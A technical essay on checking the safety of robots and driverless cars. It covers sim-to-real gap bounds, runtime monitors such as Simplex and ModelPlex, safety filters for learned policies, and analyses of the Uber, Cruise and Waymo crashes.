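Reachset conformance is closely related to keeping the real robot within a fixed distance e of the simulated one. Drawing a circle of radius e around the simulated robot at each moment produces a tube that contains the real robot. Reachset conformance allows the tube to have any shape. Suppose the real robot is within 2 centimetres of the simulated one during the first second but drifts by up to 15 centimetres later. A single e has to be 15 centimetres throughout, so engineers could not use it to show that the robot gets through a narrow doorway at the start of its route. They could show this with a tube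 that widens over time. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) looks for the model with the smallest reachable set that still contains every measurement. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) extends the method to robots that touch things, where the motion changes abruptly at contact, and demonstrates it on two robots with three degrees of freedom.

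A more flexible tube has more numbers to estimate, so it needs more data. With one number, 59 runs are enough for 95% coverage at 95% confidence. With seven, the standard bound requires 234 runs.

Lützow and colleagues fitted seven numbers to 200 recordings from a KUKA industrial robot arm. They kept an ordinary engineering model and calculated the smallest disturbances that would let it reproduce every recording from start to finish. The resulting models reproduced 98% of new recordings on average, slightly more than the guaranteed 97%. Each recording lasted only half a second, and the team cut all of them at random from the same 34 movements. The result therefore covers other half-second pieces of those movements, but not the arm doing a different job.

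Timing complicates the comparison of trajectories. If the real warehouse robot follows the simulated path exactly at 2 metres per second but half a second late, it is always one metre from the simulated robot. The usual measure gives an e of one metre, even though the real robot keeps the correct distance from the shelf. Some distance measures therefore allow small shifts in time. Allowing these shifts is harmless near a shelf but dangerous at a forklift crossing, where half a second can determine whether the robot is hit.

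Randomness can also make e large without making the robot less safe. Two identical robots on the same slippery floor may slide in different directions, so even a perfect simulator, whose slips are also random, would not match the real robot run by run. Qin and colleagues defend comparing individual runs because two systems can have similar failure rates and still behave completely differently, but someone who needs only the failure rate does not need individual runs to match. On the GoMentum track, repeated runs of the same case varied so much that a bound on individual runs would have been useless.

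### Measuring the gap one step at a time

Complete runs on hardware take a long time, and they no longer apply when the controller changes, because the new one drives the robot differently. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) instead measure the difference between simulator and robot over a single time step. They tried this on the Robotarium, a set of small wheeled robots at Georgia Tech, and on a four-legged walking robot.

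The model was the same for both machines. It has a position and a heading, and it obeys a forward speed and a turning rate exactly. The procedure has four stages:

1. Drive the robot to a random position and give it a random command.
2. After one model step (0.033 seconds for the wheeled robots, 0.1 seconds for the walking one), compare the robot's position and heading with the model's prediction.
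3. Repeat this many times and take the largest difference as the gap.
4. Add a random disturbance up to the size of this gap to every step of the model, and test controllers on the disturbed model.

The confidence calculation is the same as for complete runs. With 600 observations on the wheeled robots, the measured gap covers at least 99.5% of such steps with 95% confidence. With 100 observations on the walking robot, it covers at least 97%. The team later collected 1,800 more observations on the wheeled robots, and the gap covered more than 99.5% of them.

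The controllers had to steer between randomly placed obstacles to reach a goal. After trying at least ten sets of controllers, the team found controllers that, with 95% confidence, succeeded in at least 99% of simulated scenarios. Choosing the best of ten or more attempts weakens that confidence, because each attempt is another chance for a poor controller to pass by luck. A further check on 20,000 random scenarios supported the result.

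The team then ran the chosen controllers on the machines without adjusting them. All 40 runs on the wheeled robots and all 10 on the walking robot succeeded, but at 95% confidence the true failure rate could still be as high as 7% for the wheeled robots and 26% for the walking one. Akella and colleagues report no hardware runs of controllers that had failed the check or were designed without using the measured gap, so the experiment can't show how much using it contributed to the success.

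The gap measured for single steps also gives a weaker guarantee for complete runs. A simulated test lasts up to 200 steps, so if 0.5% of steps can exceed the gap, every run could contain such a step. Even if the steps were independent, only 37% of 200-step runs would stay within the gap throughout. Guaranteeing this for 95% of runs, however the steps depend on each other, would take about 12,000 observations.

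The gap for the wheeled robots was 0.198, in a measure that mixes metres and radians. In one step these robots can drive less than 7 millimetres and turn by about 0.1 radians, so the permitted error is larger than any movement the robot can command. The disturbed model remains usable only because it draws a new random error at every step, and the errors largely cancel. The simulated tests would not include errors that add up, such as those from a worn wheel that always pulls to the left.

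### Simulation-gap functions

A single bound on the gap must cover the worst combination of state and command. A simulation-gap function gives a separate bound for each combination, so a robot can have a small bound when driving slowly in a straight line and a larger one in a fast turn. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024) introduced the idea for deterministic simulators. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) represents the bound with a neural network.

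The latest version is in Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*. It compares a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator that includes random effects. For a state x and a command u, the function γ has to satisfy:

|average next state in the simulator − next state in the model| ≤ γ(x, u)

To find γ, the team chooses a grid of states and simulates one step many times from each state with every permitted command. A program then fits the smallest function of a chosen form that lies above all the measured differences. The team adds one allowance for states between the grid points and another for the error in estimating the average from a limited number of runs. The method assumes that the random variation is limited, that similar states lead to similar next states, and that the simulator closely resembles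 the real machine. A robot's builders most need to test the last of these assumptions.

In the main experiment, a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot had to reach a target without touching obstacles. With a controller designed using the 2024 method, the robot collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs, because that method ignores random effects. It had no collisions in 1,000 runs with a controller designed using the new method. All the runs began from the same position, so they provide little evidence about other starting points. The experiment did not use hardware, and Sangeerth and colleagues name measuring the gap on real machines as future work.

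The simulator repeated each of the 441 possible commands 1,000 times from a given state. Doing the same on a real robot would take over 70 minutes of movement for one state, plus the time to return to the starting position after each of the 441,000 steps.

The formal guarantee also covers only the average trajectory. If half the robots in a corridor hit the left wall and half hit the right, their average trajectory would still run safely down the middle. The 1,000 runs without a collision are therefore better evidence that this controller avoids collisions than the reported 95.95% guarantee.

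The bound is large compared with the movement, as it was for the wheeled robots of Akella and colleagues. It is about 0.11 metres for a step in which the TurtleBot can drive at most 0.01 metres. Putting the paper's printed constants into its own formula gives only about 0.02 metres, but this is still twice the possible movement. If errors of that size pushed a robot the wrong way at every step, no controller could keep it away from obstacles, so the actual errors in the 1,000 runs must have been much smaller.

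### Errors that grow in the closed loop

Whether a bound on single steps leads to a useful bound on complete runs depends on what the closed loop does with an existing error. Suppose each step multiplies the error so far by a factor L and adds at most g:

next error ≤ L × current error + g

With g at one millimetre, the largest possible error after 50 steps is:

| Factor L | Effect of the closed loop | Error after 50 steps |
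|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Corrects part of the error | 10 mm |
| 1.0 | Leaves the error unchanged | 50 mm |
| 1.1 | Amplifies the error | 1,164 mm |

Good feedback control is the best remedy. A robot that measures its distance from a line on the floor and steers back towards it has a factor below 1, while one that follows a stored list of wheel commands does not correct its drift.

This remedy can fail when the robot makes symbolic decisions. Suppose a planner goes round a pillar on whichever side is shorter. If the simulated robot is a millimetre to the left of the real one, they may choose opposite sides and end up two metres apart, although both are safe. A threshold on a network's output can also separate them, with a more dangerous result. If the threshold is 0.5, an obstacle that scores 0.51 in simulation and 0.49 on the real robot is detected only in simulation, and the real robot may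 keep driving towards it. No factor L describes such a jump. Engineers can measure e separately for each sequence of decisions, but they must also show which sequences the real robot can take.

There is no agreed way to measure the difference between simulated and real camera images. Counting changed pixels does not work. In an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, erasing a distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high changes only about 0.05% of the pixels. A slight change in brightness alters every pixel but may not affect the network at all.

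Complete paired runs avoid this problem, because the network processes simulated images in one run and real images in the other, and e measures only where the robot goes. Engineers can also compare the network's outputs directly, for example its estimates of the distance to the same crate in a real and a simulated image. Either result applies only to the network they tested. A retrained network may be sensitive to a difference between the images that did not affect the old one, so the engineers have to measure again.

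### Bounds for changed conditions

All these calculations assume that future runs come from the same mix of conditions as the tests. Lützow and colleagues state that their guarantees do not hold under changed operating conditions. A bound measured on a dry floor in June may be wrong in November, when forklifts bring in rainwater.

If the engineers can list the conditions, the most direct approach is to measure the difference between simulator and robot separately under each one, with 59 runs on dry floors and 59 on wet ones. They can then use the wet-floor bound whenever the floor might be wet.

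If only the mix of conditions changes, testers can reweight the runs they already have. *Conformal prediction under covariate shift*, a 2019 paper by Tibshirani and others, is based on this idea. Suppose that 6 of 60 test runs were on wet floors, but that wet floors will make up 30% of runs in winter instead of 10%. Each wet run then counts three times as much as before, and each dry run about 0.8 times. This reduces precision, because the 60 reweighted runs contain about as much information as 42 ordinary ones. The method also requires knowing the winter share of wet floors, and it assumes that the robot behaves on a wet floor in winter as it did in the tests. It cannot account for wet floors if none of the 60 runs was on one.

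A more cautious kind of conformal prediction allows for conditions that nobody has listed, provided that operation does not differ too much from the tests. In the simplest version, the engineers assume that the probability of any event changes by at most 3 percentage points between the tests and operation. A bound that covers 98% of test conditions then still covers at least 95% of runs in operation. Showing 98% coverage takes 149 test runs without an exception, instead of the 59 needed to show 95%. The engineers have to justify the 3-point limit using information about the warehouse, such as its cleaning records or how often the stock changes, because the paired tests contain no information about conditions that did not occur in them.

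## Checks made while the robot operates

Every proof and measured bound depends on conditions that can change once the robot is in service. Rain makes a floor slippery, brakes wear, and people move in ways nobody modelled. Only measurements from the working robot can show whether the conditions still hold. A runtime monitor is software that checks a property or an assumption while the robot operates. To prevent an accident, the robot also needs a safe action to take when a check fails, and enough time to take it.

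### Simplex: a switch between two controllers

The Simplex design, which goes back to work by Seto and others in the 1990s, combines a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified fallback. A switch selects which of them controls the machine.

In the warehouse robot, a neural network could drive while the fallback only brakes. The switch checks each of the network's commands before it reaches the motors, and lets it through only if the robot could still stop in time after carrying it out. Otherwise the fallback brakes. The switch can use the stopping condition from the hybrid proof, d > v²/(2b) + v·t, which requires more than 1.5 metres of free space at 2 metres per second.

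A monitor that checked the clearance itself would act too late. If it raised an alarm when the robot came within 0.3 metres of an obstacle, the robot would hit the obstacle at full speed, because it travels half a metre before its brakes take effect. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, call such monitoring fundamentally flawed for physical machines. An ordinary program can stop when it violates a property, but a robot cannot undo what it has done and try something else.

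Engineers don't have to verify the network, because the switch will reject any dangerous command. But they must verify the condition the switch checks and show that the fallback keeps the robot safe, starting from any state in which the fallback might take over. They must also make sure that a fault in the network's software cannot disable the switch.

The fallback needs working brakes and a place where stopping is safe. A robot that stops in front of a forklift may cause an accident, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight. In Mitsch and Platzer's flight example, the alternative to flying straight is to circle, which is safe only for some positions of the other aircraft, so the switch has to happen while circling is still safe.

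### ModelPlex: checking the model as well as the command

A Simplex switch of this kind relies on its model, so it will let dangerous commands through if the real brakes are weaker than b. The monitors in *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) therefore also check whether the machine moves as the model predicts. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex differs from Simplex in that it derives its monitors from the verified model, with a proof that they are correct, and its monitors cover the whole model, including the physical motion.

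Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, explain the method with a robot in a corridor. The robot is d metres from the nearest obstacle, has a top speed V, and makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. It drives slowly enough for the model to treat stopping as instantaneous. The central part of the controller monitor, which checks the proposed speed v⁺, is:

(d ≥ ε·V and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0

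The robot has a top speed of 0.5 metres per second and makes a decision every 0.2 seconds, so it can cover 0.10 metres between decisions. If the obstacle is 0.08 metres away and the unverified controller commands 0.3 metres per second, the monitor rejects the command and the fallback sets the speed to zero.

A second monitor, the plant monitor, compares successive measurements. In this model the obstacles stand still, so the distance can shrink by at most 0.10 metres in 0.2 seconds. If it shrinks from 1.00 to 0.85 metres in that time, the robot's situation no longer fits the model. The obstacle may be moving towards the robot, or the wheels may be turning too fast.

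The controller monitor can block a bad command before it has any physical effect, but the plant monitor detects a departure from the model only after it has begun. In their 2018 paper, Mitsch and Platzer prove that the fallback would keep the robot safe if it took over at the moment the departure started, but a real monitor has to wait for the next measurement. The 2016 paper guarantees a safe fallback only if the departure has a known limit; otherwise, the fallback is a best effort.

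If the warehouse robot starts braking 1.5 metres from a crate but needs 1.83 metres to stop on a slippery floor, the plant monitor may notice the weak braking almost immediately and still be too late to prevent a collision. To be safe, the robot must either assume the weaker braking from the start or test its brakes while it still has room to stop.

The proof has to cover the program that runs as well as the model. VeriPhy translates the monitors and the fallback into machine code, with proofs that the translation is correct. It uses intervals instead of single rounded numbers so that rounding cannot turn a failed check into a passed one. Bohrer and colleagues still assume, among other things, that the unverified controller cannot overwrite the monitor's memory.

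### Sensor error and slow drift

Measurements contain errors, so a monitor can't require readings to match the model exactly. The 2018 paper assumes that every reading is within a known distance Δ of the true value. A simple monitor accepts two successive readings if the model allows some pair of true values within Δ of them.

Slow drift can get past this check. Suppose the model assumes that another vehicle moves at a constant speed, and the speed sensor is accurate to 0.1 metres per second. Two readings of the same speed can then differ by up to 0.2. The readings below differ by only 0.08 each time, so the simple monitor accepts all of them:

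| Reading (m/s) | True speeds that fit this reading | True speeds that fit all readings so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.58 | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.60 |
| 0.66 | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.84 | None |

A monitor that stores the range in the last column detects at the fourth reading that no constant speed fits the readings. Mitsch and Platzer prove that this kind of monitor preserves the safety guarantee if the controller is safe for every true value in the range.

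The guarantee also depends on the sensors working within their stated error. If the warehouse robot's sensors miss a crate, their readings may fit the model of an empty aisle, and the monitor will not detect a problem.

### Checking what a model checker assumed

Proofs made with AJPF, the model checker for agent programs, often assume that certain combinations of perceptions never occur. In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) write these assumptions in a simple language. A compiler turns this text into both AJPF's model of the surroundings and a runtime monitor, so the monitor checks the same assumptions that the proof used.

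They tried this on a cruise controller for a car and on a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity patrolling four waypoints. In both cases the assumptions made the search much smaller:

| Agent | Search without assumptions | Search with assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise controller | 7,378 states, 12 min 7 s | 2,947 states, 4 min 33 s |
| Curiosity | Ran out of memory | 10,438 states, 51 s |

The team changed the car's cruise controller so that it could not override the driver. The new version passed the check only with the assumption that the driver never accelerates when it is unsafe, because a driver who keeps accelerating can prevent the car from ever braking. In the simulator, accelerating in unsafe conditions could cause a crash. The monitor reported this violation of the assumption as soon as the driver accelerated, but it could not prevent the crash.

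For the rover, the team assumed that a command to open the mast, which carries the camera, always leads to the belief "mast open". When they made the mast fail, the monitor raised an alarm only after the rover issued its next command, to turn its wheels. The monitor took an average of 0.68 milliseconds to process an event (0.5 for the car), so computation caused almost none of the delay. The monitor checks the order of events but sets no deadlines, so it would never have raised an alarm if the rover had waited for the mast without doing anything else. Ferrando and colleagues mention a timed version of their monitoring language but did not use it here.

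This method needs a correct compiler as well as a verified agent, and it includes no fallback. Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a failsafe system or a person. The failsafe must not depend on the assumption that has just failed. For the car, engineers could verify a simple braking program against every combination of perceptions, including those in which the driver accelerates in unsafe conditions.

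The monitor watches beliefs and commands, not the world itself, so it cannot notice an obstacle that the network has missed.

### A verified module for a learned policy

Vision-language-action models and similar robot policies are too large for current verifiers. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) splits such a policy into two networks. The large network handles the task, including the written instruction, and outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The small network, which has two layers of 32 units, combines this list with readings from dedicated safety sensors and chooses the action.

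The indoor robot uses a lidar (a laser scanner) to measure distances in 11 directions across the half-circle in front of it. It can turn left, turn right or drive forward. One of its five safety properties is that it must not drive forward if the three middle readings are all 0.2 metres or less. The small network must satisfy this property for every list of numbers the large network could send. The proof therefore holds even if a misunderstood instruction sends the robot to the wrong place.

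Before deployment, a verifier divides the small network's input domain into boxes and certifies those where every action satisfies the properties. In the version for the physical robot, the certified boxes cover 77.1% of the domain. When an input falls in one of them, the robot carries out the network's action directly. For other inputs, a runtime filter checks the action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

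The 77.1% figure is a share of the mathematical volume of the inputs, so it does not measure how often the robot is in a certified state or how well it handles dangerous states. Taken literally, the five properties forbid an action only when two or three neighbouring readings are all within 0.2 metres on a scale from 0 to 3. These inputs make up less than 1% of the volume, and every action is acceptable in the rest. The certificate is also probabilistic. With 97.6% confidence, violations make up at most 0.5% of the certified volume, which is not negligible when dangerous inputs make up less than 1% of the total volume.

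The hardware trial tests the filter more directly. A Stretch 2, a wheeled robot with an arm, drove to marked areas in a space of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres. With the filter, it reached its goal in 11 of 18 runs (61.1%) and never collided. Without the filter, the success rate was the same, but the robot collided in 27.8% of runs, which corresponds to 5 of 18. If the filter had no effect, there would be only about a 2% chance of all five collisions falling in the unfiltered runs.

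The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that the filter prevents collisions, but weak evidence about how often they still happen. At 95% confidence, the robot could collide in up to about 15% of runs, because 0.847¹⁸ ≈ 0.05. Lowering this limit to 1% would take 299 runs without a collision.

Simulation would have been a poor guide to how much the physical robot needed its filter. In the simulated indoor tests, the two unfiltered policies broke the safety rules in only 1.3% and 2.7% of runs. The comparison with the physical robot is rough because it used a different version of the policy, without an overhead view of the room. In simulation, the filter removed all violations but lowered one policy's success rate from 80.1% to 68.2%.

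### What "properly calibrated" leaves out

Corsi and colleagues say the guarantee carries over to hardware as long as the safety sensors are properly calibrated and their readings stay within the range used for verification. Calibration usually means that an object one metre away gives a reading of one metre. The robot needs more than that, because the software that processes a well-calibrated lidar's data can still produce a false picture of the surroundings.

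If a laser beam does not return, the software records the maximum distance, 3 metres, so glass or a shiny surface can look like open space. The filter treats this value like any other reading because it is within the permitted range.

To reduce noise, the software averages the last three to five scans, which arrive at about ten per second. Suppose a foot appears 0.15 metres away in a direction that was clear. After four scans, a five-scan average is still 0.72 metres. It falls below the 0.2-metre threshold only after the fifth scan, about half a second after the foot appeared.

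The 11 directions are 18 degrees apart, and each covers only a few neighbouring beams. At 0.2 metres, the gaps between directions are almost 6 centimetres wide, enough to hide a thin table leg.

Safety therefore depends on every obstacle in the robot's way producing a short enough reading soon enough. Engineers can test this by placing glass, black plastic and thin poles in front of the robot. Checking the calibration alone would not reveal failures to detect these objects in time.

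The filter also needs a safe action to choose. If obstacles are within 0.2 metres on both the left and the right, the properties forbid all three of the robot's actions, none of which is stopping. Adding a stop command would give the filter a safe action in this case.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can write down a limit for speed or distance, but they can't write a rule that identifies camera images a network was not trained to handle. They use detectors based on data instead, an approach usually called out-of-distribution detection. A detector might calculate how much an image differs from the training images, or how much the network's answer varies when parts of the network are switched off. If the result passes a threshold, the robot slows down, stops or asks for help. Zheng and colleagues want to combine this detection with symbolic models of the world so that the planner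 can take uncertainty into account, but they report no error rates.

A detector's usefulness depends on its miss rate, which is the share of dangerous inputs it accepts, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless inputs it rejects. Moving the threshold lowers one rate but raises the other. Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem because a robot processes many images. At ten images per second and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the warehouse robot would have a false alarm every ten seconds on average. It could wait for several alarms in a row before stopping, but it would then react later to real problems.

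In the Donkey Car experiments with altered images, the uncertainty measure that missed 16% of the failures on the physical car also raised false alarms for 21 of the 61 set-ups that worked (34%). These rates are for whole laps, and the uncertainty came from simulated images, so a detector running on the car might do better or worse.

A guard's error rates can be much higher for single images. Published figures imply that the TaxiNet guard missed about two thirds of the images where the heading estimate was wrong and rejected about 11% of those where it was correct. Those tests used recorded images, and the guard checks for signs of error rather than for unfamiliar images.

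A detector that flags unfamiliar images does not necessarily catch the network's errors. The network may correctly identify a person in an unusual costume but miss a black crate in an aisle that looks like thousands of others. The detector would then stop the robot because of the costume and let it drive into the crate. Engineers therefore need to measure how often a detector catches the network's dangerous errors, and to do this in the closed loop, because several misses in a row can have a single cause.

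### When the monitor uses the same sensors

All these checks rely on sensors, which can fail too. If the robot's camera cannot distinguish a black crate from a shadow, a monitor that uses the same camera will probably make the same mistake as the robot and fail to catch the error.

One solution is to give the monitor its own sensors. During the Stretch trial, the system that tracked the robot's position gave a wrong location. The robot lost its way but kept avoiding obstacles, because the filter used only the lidar. This supports separating task sensors from safety sensors, but it is a single incident and does not show what happens if the lidar fails.

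A second sensor helps less if it tends to fail when the first one does. Suppose a camera misses 2% of obstacles and a lidar misses 1%. If the failures are independent, both miss an obstacle 0.02% of the time, or once in 5,000. If the camera also misses everything the lidar misses, both miss an obstacle 1% of the time, and the camera adds nothing. Both could miss black plastic, since both depend on reflected light. Pairing either one with a bumper switch or an ultrasonic sensor would be better, though a bumper works only at speeds low enough for contact to be harmless.

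The other response is to use conservative limits. If the warehouse robot's distance readings may be wrong by up to 0.1 metres and its speed readings by up to 0.1 metres per second, designers can set the switch to allow for the largest error in both. At a measured speed of 2 metres per second, the switch then triggers braking when the distance reading falls below about 1.73 metres instead of 1.5. The robot loses some time by braking earlier, but errors of up to those sizes can no longer cause a collision.

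A wider margin does not help with an obstacle that produces no reading, so the robot has to treat missing data as a possible obstacle and drive slowly enough to stop within the floor it can see is clear. In the small space of the Stretch trial, a lidar with a range of 12 metres should almost always get a return, so a missing return would be a good reason to stop. In a large hall with nothing in range, the same rule would stop the robot unnecessarily.

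Neither reply removes the need for an assumption about sensing, but they can make that assumption easier to test. Engineers have to show that at least one of several simple sensors detects each obstacle in time, rather than that a network recognises every obstacle.

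## Investigated failures of deployed vehicles

Every proof, test and monitor relies on assumptions, and an accident can show which were false. Investigators work backwards through the recorded data, from the vehicle's movement to the rule that commanded it, then to the facts that triggered the rule and the sensor readings behind those facts. They may find that perception supplied a wrong fact, or that the rule was wrong for the situation even with correct facts. Sometimes the vehicle, or something else on the road, moved in a way the software's model did not allow for.

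In the United States, two kinds of public document record findings about failures of driverless cars. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, publishes reports on accidents it investigates. Manufacturers that recall a vehicle or its software file a report with the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if they have already fixed the problem with a software update.

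### Changing labels in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a driverless car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Two NTSB reports describe the crash. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the main account, and the *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the software.

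The car detected objects with a laser scanner, radars and cameras, and labelled each one "vehicle", "pedestrian", "bicycle" or "other". It then predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. The software gave a vehicle in a lane the goal of continuing along it. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software predicted that it would stay where it was. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could predict their path from their speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

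Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the earlier positions. Suppose a person is 4 metres to the left of the car's lane, and 3.3 metres half a second later. The two positions show that the person is walking towards the lane at 1.4 metres per second and will reach it in about 2.4 seconds. If the label changed between them, the software would use only the second position, which doesn't show any movement.

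The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and never labelled her correctly:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the left lane |
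| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Each time the software changed her label, except the last, it predicted that she would stand still. When a label lasted long enough for the software to use her earlier positions, it assumed she had the goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the road instead of across it. The car planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later it no longer could.

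### The programmed delay

The software defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that increased by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, it held back its planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

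After the delay, the car would brake up to its limit only if this could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before the impact the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the crash. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. If the car could have braked at its limit of 7 m/s² immediately, it would have hit her at about 18 mph. Because the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, the impact speed would have been more than 30 mph. Stopping within both limits required about 42 metres, so the car had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before the impact, when it was predicting that she would continue along the left lane.

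The perception system mislabelled the pedestrian, but the rules made those errors much more dangerous. Designers should expect a network's labels to change when an object is unusual, such as a person with a bicycle in the dark. If the rules had kept her earlier positions, the system could have detected her sideways movement whatever her label was.

A model checker could have exposed this rule before the car went on the road. Engineers could have modeled a person walking across the road and let the person's label change freely at every step, as AJPF does with an agent's perceptions. They would then check whether the car always predicts the crossing early enough to stop. A run in which the label changes at every step is a counterexample, because the software never uses the person's earlier positions and so cannot predict the crossing. But somebody must first decide that the car has to handle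 people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber's staff knew that people did this. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators reported occasionally meeting such pedestrians, and operator training covered them.

### Two missing safeguards

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and operator supervision. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, so the design depended on assumptions about human attention as well as sensors and rules.

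The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

Later tests suggest that Volvo's system would have helped. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

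Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the delay, let braking build up four times as fast, allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe, and kept Volvo's system switched on. When Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a version from September 2018, it recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is weak evidence of general improvement, because Uber ran the test itself on a case its engineers had known about for six months. Variations with other clothing, speeds and crossing angles would have been a harder test.

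### A side impact that was not one

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The driverless car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). It braked hard and moved to the right, but hit her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. It stopped, then drove on to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

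Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that, after a collision, part of the software chose whether the car should pull over or stay where it was, based on who else was involved, how severe the impact seemed, and whether it was at the front or the side. The software classified this impact as a side collision and commanded the car to pull over. Moving was more dangerous than staying because a person was under the car, although pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision with another car, since it clears the road.

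Exponent, an engineering consultancy, investigated the technical causes. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the car correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the impact. According to Carrier Management (2024), it then drove on because it failed to detect where the pedestrian was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera until the final stop. The software briefly detected them but did not track her. The software also failed to recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, where it had much less reason to pull over.

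The immediate cause was that the software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the rule then did what its designers intended for that kind of collision. The car had been tracking a pedestrian directly in front of it, then hit something and lost track of her. A better rule would have kept the car still until the software had located every person it had been tracking, which would have worked even with the impact misclassified.

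Road testing was unlikely to reveal this fault. Using past driving data and simulations, Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at one every 10 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles for a 95% chance of at least one such collision. Engineers could instead have simulated a person lying in front of the car, and Cruise simulated comparable situations after the crash. But an earlier simulation would have exposed the fault only if it reproduced the impact and the camera's view of the pedestrian's legs well enough to cause the same errors.

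The recall covered 950 copies of the software. Cruise states that the car would have stayed still on 2 October if it had been running the updated software, but the filing does not describe how the company established this. Cruise had already installed the update on its supervised test cars.

### Waymo's towed truck and utility pole

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, filed its first recall after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other in Phoenix. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion. In a public account, Waymo (2024) says the error occurred because the two trucks continued to point in different directions.

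The towed pickup did not move as the car's model predicted. A vehicle driving normally at 10 metres per second and pointing 15 degrees to the left shifts about 2.6 metres to the left every second, but a towed one can keep that angle and go straight on. A runtime monitor could have compared each prediction with the pickup's actual position a second later. After several predictions had missed widely in the same direction, the car could have kept its distance from the pickup.

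The second collision also shows how a shared fault affects a fleet. Both cars ran the same software, so when one failed, the next was more likely to fail in the same situation.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* describes an earlier, related problem. Cruise's software could misjudge the motion of articulated vehicles, which bend in the middle. Cruise installed a fix in March 2023, nine months before the Phoenix collisions. Other developers could have used the filing to create simulated tests with trailers and towed vehicles.

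The next recall followed a collision with a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley in May 2024. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), four conditions had to coincide:

- the pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface
- perception gave the pole a low "damage score"
- the pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over
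- there was nothing else near the pole that the car would avoid

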